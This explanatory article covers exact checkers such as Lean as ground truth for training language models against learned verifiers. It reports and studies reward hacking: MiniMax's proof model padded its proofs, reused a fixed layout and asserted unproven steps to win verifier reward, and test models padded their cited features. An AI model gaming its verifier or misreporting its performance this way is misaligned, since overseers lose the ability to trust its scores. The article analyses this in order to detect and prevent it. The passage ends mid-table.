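# Exact checkers as ground truth for adversarial training of language models

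## What is an exact checker, and what is adversarial training?

An exact checker is a program that decides by fixed rules whether a formal proof, a computation or a finite case holds. Examples include a program that tests whether a chess move is legal and the proof checker inside Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. Adversarial training improves a machine-learning model by searching for cases where it fails and then training it on them. A second model often does the searching.

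Exact checkers and adversarial training are used together in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers want these models to produce correct proofs, programs and answers, but training involves far more attempts than people could grade. Many developers therefore use a learned verifier, a trained model that scores another model's output for correctness. Unlike an exact checker, it can read ordinary prose, but it makes mistakes, and training can push the other model towards outputs that exploit them. Anchoring means correcting a learned verifier, or the training that uses it, with labels from an exact checker.

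### Learning from a checker's reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that behaviour with a high score, called the reward, becomes more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often compute that reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the usual loop. The model writes several responses to one prompt. A verifier compares each response with a reference, such as an answer key or a set of tests, and gives the response a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then shifts the model towards the responses that scored above the group's average.

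The number that drives this shift is the group-relative advantage. It belongs to an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which, according to *OR Else* (2026), first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. For each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model answers one problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer has the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If an answer contains a bad step but happens to end correctly,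 training therefore reinforces the bad step as much as the good ones.

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A rare success has a large effect on the update. If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is about +2.65, the highest value that a group of eight can produce from rewards of 0 and 1. Some later variants drop the division by the standard deviation, which removes part of the extra weight on rare successes.

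The formula does not correct errors in the rewards. Suppose the verifier in the first example also accepts one of the six wrong answers. All three accepted answers now have an advantage of about +1.29, so the wrong answer is reinforced as strongly as the right ones, whose advantage has fallen by about a quarter. On a harder problem, where all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets the maximum advantage of +2.65. Gupta and Joshi observe that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. These figures suggest that each mistake does the most damage on problems the model cannot yet solve.

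### The two ways a verifier can err

A yes-or-no verifier can make two kinds of error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard statistical terms for them, false positive and false negative.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier accepts** | Correct acceptance | Accepted error (false positive) |
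| **The verifier rejects** | Wrongful rejection (false negative) | Correct rejection |

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong output and complete if it never rejects a right one. Either property is easy to get alone, because a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. An accepted error is a wrong output that the verifier in use accepts, and most problems in adversarial training involve accepted errors.

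Real verifiers tend to make one kind of error more than the other. Gupta and Joshi report that, on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, a rule for comparing final answers produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

A verifier can follow fixed rules and still not be sound or complete for the question its designers had in mind, because it is exact only about the question its rules state. A program that compares answers character by character will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". One audit in the same survey found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. Both programs follow their rules without fail, but the rules test something other than whether the answer is right.

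### How Lean checks a proof

For formal proofs the question is whether a given text proves a given statement from given axioms and definitions. Here is a short theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

In English, the statement is that for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds. The statement ends at `:=`, and the proof follows.

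Lean treats a proposition as a type. In programming, a type is a label such as "whole number" or "text" that determines what one can do with a value. According to Lean's tutorial, the type p contains the proofs of the proposition p, so proving p means constructing an object of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that an expression has the right type, which is mechanical.

The reference manual of Lean divides the processing of a file into stages. A parser first turns the characters of the theorem into a tree. Lean then expands shorthand, so that `p ∧ q` becomes `And p q`. Next comes elaboration, which fills in everything that the author left implicit and produces an expression in a much simpler core language. In this example the elaborator has to work out what the angle brackets stand for. The goal is a proof of "q and p", and the standard way to build a proof of an "and" is a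 rule called `And.intro`, which takes a proof of each half. The result is roughly this:

```
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

This expression goes to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that makes the final decision. The kernel works through the types from the inside out. The hypothesis h has type `p ∧ q`. `And.right` takes a proof of an "and" and returns a proof of its second half, so `And.right h` has type q. `And.left` returns a proof of the first half, so `And.left h` has type p. `And.intro` combines the proofs of q and p into a proof of `q ∧ p`, which is the type given in the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

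Longer proofs usually consist of tactics, commands that build such an expression piece by piece, but the kernel still receives the same kind of object. This is why a language model can write the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that a program of any complexity can search for a proof without adding to what one must trust, because its result has to be an expression that the kernel can check. The kernel can stay small because the elaborator has already done the difficult work. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel in other languages, so a bug in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with another.

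A major mathematical result now depends on this arrangement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to digest. A day after its release, the Lean community and the community behind Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had run it through Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers.

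That certificate covered both the statement and the proof. Formalisation means translating an ordinary-language statement or proof into a language that a checker can read. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement it receives, but people must judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Lean, like other software, has also had bugs.

### What other exact checkers settle

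Running a program on an input shows only what the program does on that input. HumanEval is a widely used set of programming problems, and when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, the measured success of some models fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. The original tests were correct on the inputs they covered but missed failures on others. Formal verification closes this gap by requiring a proof that the program meets a written specification on every input the specification allows. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with unit tests, which can miss mistakes such as a loop that runs one step too far.

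The rules of a game determine whether a move is legal and who has won a finished game, but they don't directly determine who is winning halfway through. For Go, the program KataGo combines a neural network with search to estimate each side's chance of winning. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) classes KataGo with theorem provers as a "programmatic verifier", since both are computations outside the language model. They differ for the purposes of anchoring because KataGo's estimate comes from a trained model and can be wrong.

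Enumeration settles a claim about a finite set by trying every member. For example, a computer can prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 by checking all 40 values. The check doesn't cover n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 times 41 and therefore not prime.

### What acceptance and rejection establish

If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement holds, given the axioms and definitions behind it, but the statement may still be true if Lean rejects the proof. For example, if the proof of the theorem above had been `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, Lean would have reported a type mismatch, because the first slot needs a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p. Lean would have rejected this proof even though the theorem is true. Lean's result therefore always shows whether the given proof is valid, but it settles whether the statement is true only when the proof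 is accepted.

Ananthula and Kumarappan built a dataset of such failures by breaking correct Lean proofs of simple facts in seven ways, such as deleting the last line or misnaming a variable. One broken proof of a + b = b + a uses the corresponding rule for multiplication. Lean rejects the proof, but the theorem is still true, so a model that learned from these labels to call the *theorem* false would be wrong.

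Rejections also depend heavily on how hard it is to write a proof that the checker can read. Zhao and colleagues gave models 77 classical algorithms to implement and prove correct, with matching specifications in three verification systems. Gemini-3 Flash, an earlier Google model, got 55.8% of its solutions past the checker in Dafny and 9.1% in Lean. Because the tasks were the same, faulty algorithms cannot explain most of the Lean failures. The researchers trace many of them to difficulty finding the right proof steps, and to tactics and lemmas that the models made up.

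Showing that a claim is false requires positive evidence. For a claim about all numbers, one counterexample is enough: n = 40 refutes the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. For a claim that some member of a finite set has a property, it is enough to check every member and find none that has it. Otherwise, one must prove the negation. In Lean, "not p" means "p implies False", and proving it requires an expression of that type, which the kernel checks like any other. In the Lean manual's examples, the `decide` tactic proves that 2 + 2 is not 5 and establishes that "1 ≠ 1" is false. If Lean has no information about a proposition, `decide` gets stuck and the proposition stays open.

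This matters when a training scheme needs to label a claim as wrong. If a learned verifier approves a claim and an hour's search finds no Lean proof of it, the verifier may have approved a false claim, or the search may have been too short. Labelling the claim "wrong" on that evidence would train the verifier to reject true claims that are hard to prove.

### Who the adversary is

In the simplest case, the adversary arises unintentionally. A generator, the model that writes the answers, earns reward whenever the verifier accepts, and training uncovers the verifier's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted a flaw in a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". By the end of training, the model solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when the checker did not have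 the flaw. The model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. It is called reward hacking when the trained reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, gives this danger as a reason for using rule-based rewards in reasoning tasks, since a reward that comes from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

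An attacker, by contrast, is a model rewarded for producing errors that the verifier accepts or for finding inputs on which another model fails. In the earlier example of eight answers, the verifier accepted two right ones and one wrong one, and under ordinary training all three had an advantage of +1.29. If only accepted errors earn reward, the wrong answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the two right answers have −0.38, the same as the errors that the verifier caught. The model's whole task is then to search for weaknesses, as it is for one side in some prover-verifier games. But this reward depends on both the verifier's verdict and whether the answer is actually right, which has to be established independently of the verifier. The attack success rate, the share of an attacker's attempts that truly succeed, also requires this independent check. Lean's developers plan for deliberate attacks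 too. Their manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

Other attackers write problems for a second model, the solver, and earn reward when it struggles. The solver learns nothing from a group of eight failed attempts, so the useful problems are those it solves some of the time. If the attacker earns reward for every failure, however, it's easier to pose problems with no solution or ask for proofs of false theorems. Lean rejects the solver's failed proofs whether the theorem is false or merely hard, so this kind of training needs evidence that each problem can be solved, such as a proof that the kernel has already accepted.

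## What goes wrong when a learned verifier is the only judge?

Researchers first measured this problem in reward models, which developers train to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training pushes hard against such a model. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stood in for people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences and then trained a language model to score well on a proxy. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed this curve:

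gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training beyond that point makes the model worse. Larger proxies and more preference data helped. A penalty for moving away from the starting point had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

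The achievable gain rises slowly with more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that it grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. If K is larger than log M, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M and raises the gain by only about 41%. Both studies used a learned model as the standard of truth, so their curves would not show any error that this model shared with the proxy.

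Learned verifiers of mathematical answers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average rate of accepted errors to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Some verifiers instead reject many correct answers. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A weakness can also take many training iterations to appear. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from a small fine-tuned verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's scores for about 450 iterations before the two diverged.

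### Reward hacking in MiniMax's proof training

The AI company MiniMax ran into this problem when it trained models to write olympiad proofs in ordinary language. Lean cannot check such proofs, so the reward had to come from a learned verifier. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a first attempt with the company's M2 series, in which a single language model marked each proof against a grading scheme. The training scores looked good for several hundred iterations.

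Much of the apparent progress came from changes in style. The proofs nearly tripled in length, from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, which gave them more chances to match keywords in the grading scheme. Most came to follow one fixed layout, even for problems where it made no mathematical sense. At the hardest point of an argument, the model often asserted the result without proving it. It also picked up wording that this verifier scored generously.

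The reward could not reveal any of this, because it stays the same when probability shifts from right answers to wrong answers that the verifier accepts, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. A companion article, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, compares the training scores with those of an independent scorer. During the run, the share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 with the training verifier but at most 0.3 with the independent scorer rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. The team also built a dashboard of nine warning signs, including growing length, repeated layouts and a widening gap between training and evaluation scores.

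Chen and colleagues then took 30 proofs with perfect training scores from late in the run and had another model regrade them. It graded 5 as correct, 15 as partly correct and 10 as incorrect, with a mean score of 0.55, compared with 0.99 from the training verifier. In one of the failures, the prompt for a tiling problem was missing its figure. The trained model assumed the tile was a two-by-two square, solved that problem instead and received full marks.

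The second model made mistakes too. Its refutation of one proof gave (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as 9, when the value is 8. Its rejection of another proof, about moving coins between boxes, relied on the false premise that no move could change the remainder of a certain weighted sum. One permitted move changes that sum from 63 to 66. Both proofs had serious gaps and may have deserved low marks. Still, the figure of 5 correct proofs out of 30 comes from this model's grading, and a few lines of code would have caught both errors.

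### The rebuilt verifier

For its next series, M3, MiniMax replaced the single verifier with four layers.

| Layer | What it does | What it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Give zero to empty, repetitive, unfinished or over-long outputs before any model reads them | Excessive length and malformed outputs |
| Rewriting | A model removes stock openings, step headings and verification sections | Credit for layout or favoured wording |
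| Three judges | Two mark against a grading scheme, while a third looks for errors without one | Skipped steps and the habits of a single judge |
| Lowest score | The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward | Errors that only some of the judges accept |

The last layer makes the verifier deliberately strict by using the lowest of the three judges' scores as the reward. If the judges give 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.7 but the reward is 0.2. Chen and colleagues accept the extra wrongful rejections because a wrongful rejection usually loses one candidate proof, while training on an accepted error teaches the model to repeat it. Taking the minimum doesn't catch an error that all three judges miss. MiniMax used two different models as judges to make shared errors less likely.

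The team also discarded any group of proofs whose scores were nearly equal. Suppose seven proofs score 0.50 and an eighth scores 0.52. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth proof the maximum advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer would get. If the difference of 0.02 is noise, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality.

Results from another system support the strict rule. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), an account of training Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, describes a verifier that accepts a proof only if all 16 of its judgments are favourable. Lowering the threshold to 14 raised the false-accept rate from about 1% to 17%, and the verifier accepted one more incorrect proof for each additional correct one. But this verifier selected proofs during a search, and a model in training would have had many more chances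 to adapt to the verifier's weaknesses.

M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. An expert review found that every proof with full marks was complete and correct. These results don't isolate the effect of the new verifier, since M3 was a newer model and a search over many candidate proofs added 8 and 10 points to its scores. The strict reward also affected how M3 writes, and its proofs for the more routine problems were correct but relied on exhaustive case analysis. MiniMax then trained M3 to reproduce the verdicts of the four-layer verifier, so M3 may have inherited any errors the judges shared.

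### A task with an exact true score

MiniMax could compare its verifier only with other fallible judges. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true score of every output. A language model must explain the decisions of access-control policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the tool and the destination. These combine into 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to compute the decision for every one.

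The model sees a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A fixed program then extracts the features that the explanation cites. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever values the other features take. A minimal reason is a sufficient set from which nothing can be removed. Ten features form only 1,024 possible sets, so the checker can find every minimal reason by consulting the full table of decisions. It then computes:

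- precision = the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason
- recall = the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation cites
- true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), less penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision

Late in one run, for example, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1, but its precision was 3/8, so its true score was 0.55.

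This score assesses the reasons behind a decision, which a check of the final answer cannot do. It is exact about the rules and the requests, but it relies on pattern matching to identify which features the prose cites. The researchers used a language model, not people, to audit that step.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on example explanations. The fine-tuned model had a true score of 0.731 on 96 requests from policies it had never trained on. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning with the exact reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905, a mean of 0.871. The researchers then trained the same starting model against seven kinds of deliberately flawed verifier. The exact checker scored every output during these runs, but its scores did not affect training.

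### What the flawed verifiers did to training

**Padding.** One verifier, the sufficiency proxy, measures how close the cited features come to determining the decision. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so an explanation that cites nearly everything gets the maximum score. The model learned to exploit this flaw. By the end of training, the proxy's average score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true score ended at 0.639, and the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations became shorter in both runs, so the length warning on MiniMax's dashboard would not have flagged the problem. A verifier that measured recall but not precision led to the same behaviour, with an average score of 0.974 against a true score of 0.692.

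The outcome-only verifier checks only whether the explanation states the right decision, just as many training schemes check only the final answer. The prompt already contained the decision, so almost every explanation passed. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight explanations in the group got the same score, so the model learned nothing from those steps. The model's true score ended at 0.714.

Another verifier makes random mistakes about which features an explanation cites. With ten features and a 15% error rate on each, about 80% of explanations contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The final true score was 0.821 at an error rate of 5%, 0.678 at 15% and 0.641 at 30%. The noisy verifier scored the model's explanations below their true value, so the training record understated the model's performance. An earlier set-up, which did not limit the size of each update, was unstable in general.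 Its run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083, and one run with the exact reward also fell, to 0.401.

Some verifiers gave wrong scores but did no harm, because they mostly ranked the explanations correctly. One used an outdated policy with a rule missing. Its average scores late in training were 0.619 and 0.458 in two runs, yet the true scores reached 0.875 and 0.840. The advantage is computed by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If a verifier replaces every reward r with ar + b, where a is positive, the subtraction removes b and the division removes a, so the model receives the same training signal. With another verifier, which could not tell closely related features apart, the true scores ended at 0.844 and 0.806.

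The only learned verifier in the experiment also did no measurable harm. The researchers had Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, extract the cited features in place of the fixed program, and the true score reached 0.865. They ran this test once, and the model's role was narrow because a program still turned its list of features into a score. The result is therefore weak evidence about using a model to grade a whole proof.

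### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that an audit of the verifier can predict which of these outcomes will follow. They wrote test explanations whose cited features they knew in advance. Some were faithful, and others were incomplete, padded, irrelevant or wrong about the decision. They then took pairs with different true scores and checked which explanation the verifier scored higher. Selection error is the probability that the verifier ranks the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half. This error is 0 for an exact verifier and 0.5 for a coin toss.

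The audit also records the signed gap, which is the verifier's score minus the true score, averaged. The gap is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one. In the table below, the loss is the mean true score under the exact reward, 0.871, minus the score each run reached. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Loss in true score |
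|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.051 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.230 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027, 0.065 |
| Language model as extractor | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 |

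A low selection error generally went with little harm. Where it was high, optimistic verifiers led to padding and pessimistic ones to dilution. The outcome-only verifier was optimistic too, so telling its failure apart from padding takes a short trial run, which shows how often all the scores in a group are equal. The researchers summarised the pattern as:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

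The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first run with the sufficiency proxy, 54.7% of the steps had a signal, so the formula gives a loss of about 0.21 (1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547), close to the actual 0.204. But the researchers did this audit after the original runs had finished, so this is a fit to past results.

The gap between the two constants is easy to misread. The recall-only verifier and the one with 15% noise had almost the same selection error, and the noisy one did slightly more damage in these runs. Optimism looks worse in the formula because the recall-only verifier did nearly as much harm while giving a training signal in only half of its steps. Whether a verifier is optimistic or pessimistic can also depend on the test material. The language-model extractor was pessimistic on the test explanations, but at the start of training it gave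 the model's own explanations 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. The researchers had informally expected hacking because of that high score, but the audit on the test explanations predicted the outcome better.

The audit requires the true score of every test explanation, but no model training. In this experiment, the exact checker provides those scores.

### What did and did not replicate

The researchers rebuilt the training program in different software and repeated the experiment under eight more configurations, some with a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. They recorded their predictions before the runs. The sufficiency proxy lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and overstated it every time. The other patterns also recurred, and optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error and share of useful steps. This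 time the raw losses also differed clearly, at 0.122 for the recall-only verifier and 0.018 for 15% noise.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from the sufficiency proxy averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The constants in the formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The researchers tested whether the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the length of training explained the difference, and none did. An 8-billion-parameter model did not fit in their hardware's memory, so the results cover only models of about 4 billion parameters.

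One comparison suggests that a model needs some skill before it can exploit a flaw. After a short period of preparatory fine-tuning, Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.017 when trained with the sufficiency proxy, which is indistinguishable from zero. After longer preparation it lost 0.087. Losses with the outcome-only verifier were less predictable, at 0.019 in one run and 0.094 in another with the same settings. That verifier's scores stayed near the maximum, which left almost no training signal, so a model can get worse unnoticed even when the signal is that weak.

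The team also tried training on 14 real policies from public software projects, but the task was too easy to be informative. Even under the exact reward, 85 of 150 steps had no signal, and none of the flawed verifiers did damage distinguishable from zero. The team learned more when it had models trained on the artificial policies explain five of the real ones. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Yet its average score on the exact measure was 0.779, the highest of the six models, though the differences were within the margin of error. Several of these policies have only three to five features, so citing nearly all of them lowers precision only slightly. The researchers could see the padding only when they looked at precision and recall separately.

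## Can training reveal a verifier's mistakes without an outside standard?

The exact checker in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* revealed the damage that flawed verifiers did during training, but most training runs have only the verifier's score. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on a checker's verdicts), Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin prove that, in general, the complete record of such a run cannot show even whether the verifier has accepted a wrong answer.

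The analysis sorts a model's responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The verifier rewards correct responses and accepted errors equally, so the average reward is the probability of acceptance.

### When accepted errors take over

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving a correct answer to a problem, a 60% chance of giving a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer that the verifier rejects. Each of the three answers has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Training changes the scores in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest. One large step changes them by +0.2, +0.6 and −0.8, and the probabilities become 17.1%, 76.6% and 6.3%. The average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.94, but the model is right less often. The correct answer's score went up, but the accepted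 wrong answer's score went up three times as much because the model was already giving that answer three times as often.

For the general case, let c be the probability of a correct response and e the probability of an accepted error. The verifier then accepts a response with probability p = c + e, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong is q = e/p. Let s_C, s_E and s_R be the gradients, with respect to the model's parameters, of the log of the total probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, respectively.

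Training follows g, the gradient of p, so log(e/c) changes at the rate (s_E − s_C)·g. There are two ways to write g. Since p = c + e, it equals c·s_C + e·s_E. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, it also equals −(1 − p)·s_R. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p and the second by p, and adding them, gives

g = p(1 − p) × [(s_C − s_R) + q(s_E − s_C)]

and therefore

rate of change of log(e/c) = p(1 − p) × [(s_E − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + q‖s_E − s_C‖²]

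The share of accepted errors grows exactly when the sum in the square brackets is positive. Moya and colleagues call the term containing q "hack bias". This term is never negative, and it grows with q because the model learns from its own samples, so the reward reinforces accepted errors more when the model produces more of them.

The other term is "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose correct proofs tend to be tidier than rejected ones, and accepted wrong proofs are tidier still. Training then rewards tidiness, which helps the wrong proofs most. Leakage can also be negative, which works against the errors. In the three-answer example, leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, or 1.5, so the share of errors grows. In that model, it grows whenever errors make up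 more than half of the accepted answers.

A growing share of errors, q, doesn't always make the model worse, because acceptance, p, is rising too. Correctness falls only if p times the growth rate of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth rate of p. At the start of the example, these products are 0.0120 and 0.0104, so correctness falls.

The researchers tested the condition in a contextual bandit, a simple learning problem in which a model picks one response from a fixed list. With eight prompts and 48 responses to each, they could compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted two-thirds of responses at the start. When half of the accepted responses were wrong, correctness fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising along with the reward.

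The rejected responses also mattered. With an initial error share of 30% and an initial hack bias of 1.2, the researchers varied the leakage by changing only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness began to fall early in training with an initial leakage of +1 and later with −1, but it did not fall with −3. Two verifiers with the same initial error share can therefore lead to opposite results.

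### Two truths, one record

Suppose a verifier accepts two different programs, A and B, for the same task. In one possible world A is right and B is wrong, and in another the reverse is true. If the same training is run in both worlds, with the same starting model and random choices, then at every step the model writes the same program, the verifier gives the same verdict and the algorithm makes the same update, because none of these depends on which program is right. The two runs therefore produce the same record, including every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient.

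All three of the paper's limits follow from this argument. To detect accepted errors, a monitor must distinguish the case where every accepted response is right from the case where some are wrong. A monitor that uses only the record raises the alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that the verifier has accepted some errors does not help identify them. A monitor that labels B as wrong is correct in one world and mistaken in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

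Even without trying to identify errors, no adjustment to training based only on the record can be guaranteed to make accepted errors less likely without also making correct responses less likely. The record is the same in both worlds, so the adjustment is too. If it makes A rarer but not B, it suppresses an error in one world and a correct program in the other.

This limit applies to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the verifier accepts 70% of responses at the start and the penalty has a weight of 10, the formulas in the paper imply that the probability of accepted errors can change by at most about 12 percentage points. The penalty does not determine whether that probability rises or falls.

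The researchers also tried penalizing the size of the reward gradient. They evaluated each bandit run twice, swapping which accepted responses counted as correct. No update reduced errors and preserved correct responses under both labellings. Without the penalty, training succeeded at none of the recorded times under one labelling and at all of them under the other. With the largest penalty, it succeeded less than 25% of the time under the first labelling and never under the second.

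### What the limits assume

The limits rule out a guarantee that covers every possible truth consistent with the verdicts. A monitor may still work on a particular task if someone knows enough about the task to exclude some of these possibilities. MiniMax's warning signs depend on this kind of knowledge. A sudden tripling in proof length is suspicious only to someone who knows roughly how long a good proof should be, and the verdicts don't contain that information.

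The analysis also assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed and that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If the verifier does reject some correct responses, the three limits still hold, because there are more possible truths to tell apart. But the guarantee for audits described below would need a further condition, because accepted errors could become rarer while the model also gave fewer of the correct responses that the verifier rejects.

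The growth condition describes training in infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, but real training takes finite steps based on samples. Taking finite steps along the exact gradient changed the bandit results by only about 0.01 at the largest step size.

### How audits break the tie

An audit shows whether a particular accepted response is correct. If it shows that program A is wrong, it rules out the world in which A is right. An exact checker can supply audits if it can settle the question either way, for example by enumeration. A failed search for a Lean proof doesn't show that the response is wrong.

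The simplest way to use audits is to subtract a multiple λ of the gradient of e from each update, which pushes the model away from the errors the audits reveal. But all responses share the same parameters, so this can also suppress correct responses. Projected audit correction first removes the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient, so the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows. Since p = c + e, any probability the correction takes from errors must then go to correct responses.

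The table shows both methods in the three-answer example, with λ = 2 and every accepted answer audited. The figures are rates of change at the start of training.

| Update | Correct | Accepted errors | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | −0.0016 | +0.0432 | +0.0416 |
| With unprojected correction | +0.0848 | −0.1296 | −0.0448 |
| With projected correction | +0.0815 | −0.0399 | +0.0416 |

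The unprojected correction removes errors faster, but some of their probability goes to rejected answers.

The projected correction reduces errors only if it is stronger than the verifier's push towards them, which in this example requires λ to be above 1.04. For a whole run, Moya and colleagues prove a bound on the share of errors after time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

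In this formula only, e is the base of natural logarithms. D is an upper limit on the verifier's pressure towards errors, and κ is a lower limit on the effectiveness of the correction. The initial share of errors decays exponentially, but a remainder of at most D/(4λκ) persists if the pressure continues. The proof requires audits to cover every accepted error the model produces and the correction to remain effective throughout the run. The second requirement cannot be met if the gradient of e points entirely along the reward gradient.

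Partial audits can work if the errors they reveal push the model in roughly the right direction. In a version of the bandit with a small neural network, auditing a small fixed fraction of the responses left many errors, while auditing a larger fraction brought them close to zero.

### Testing audits on a language model

The researchers also tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121122 becomes 122112122121. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that ended correctly but was wrong earlier, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. Before the test, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier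 would reject.

Each run had 20 rounds and 320 sampled responses. The table shows the results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
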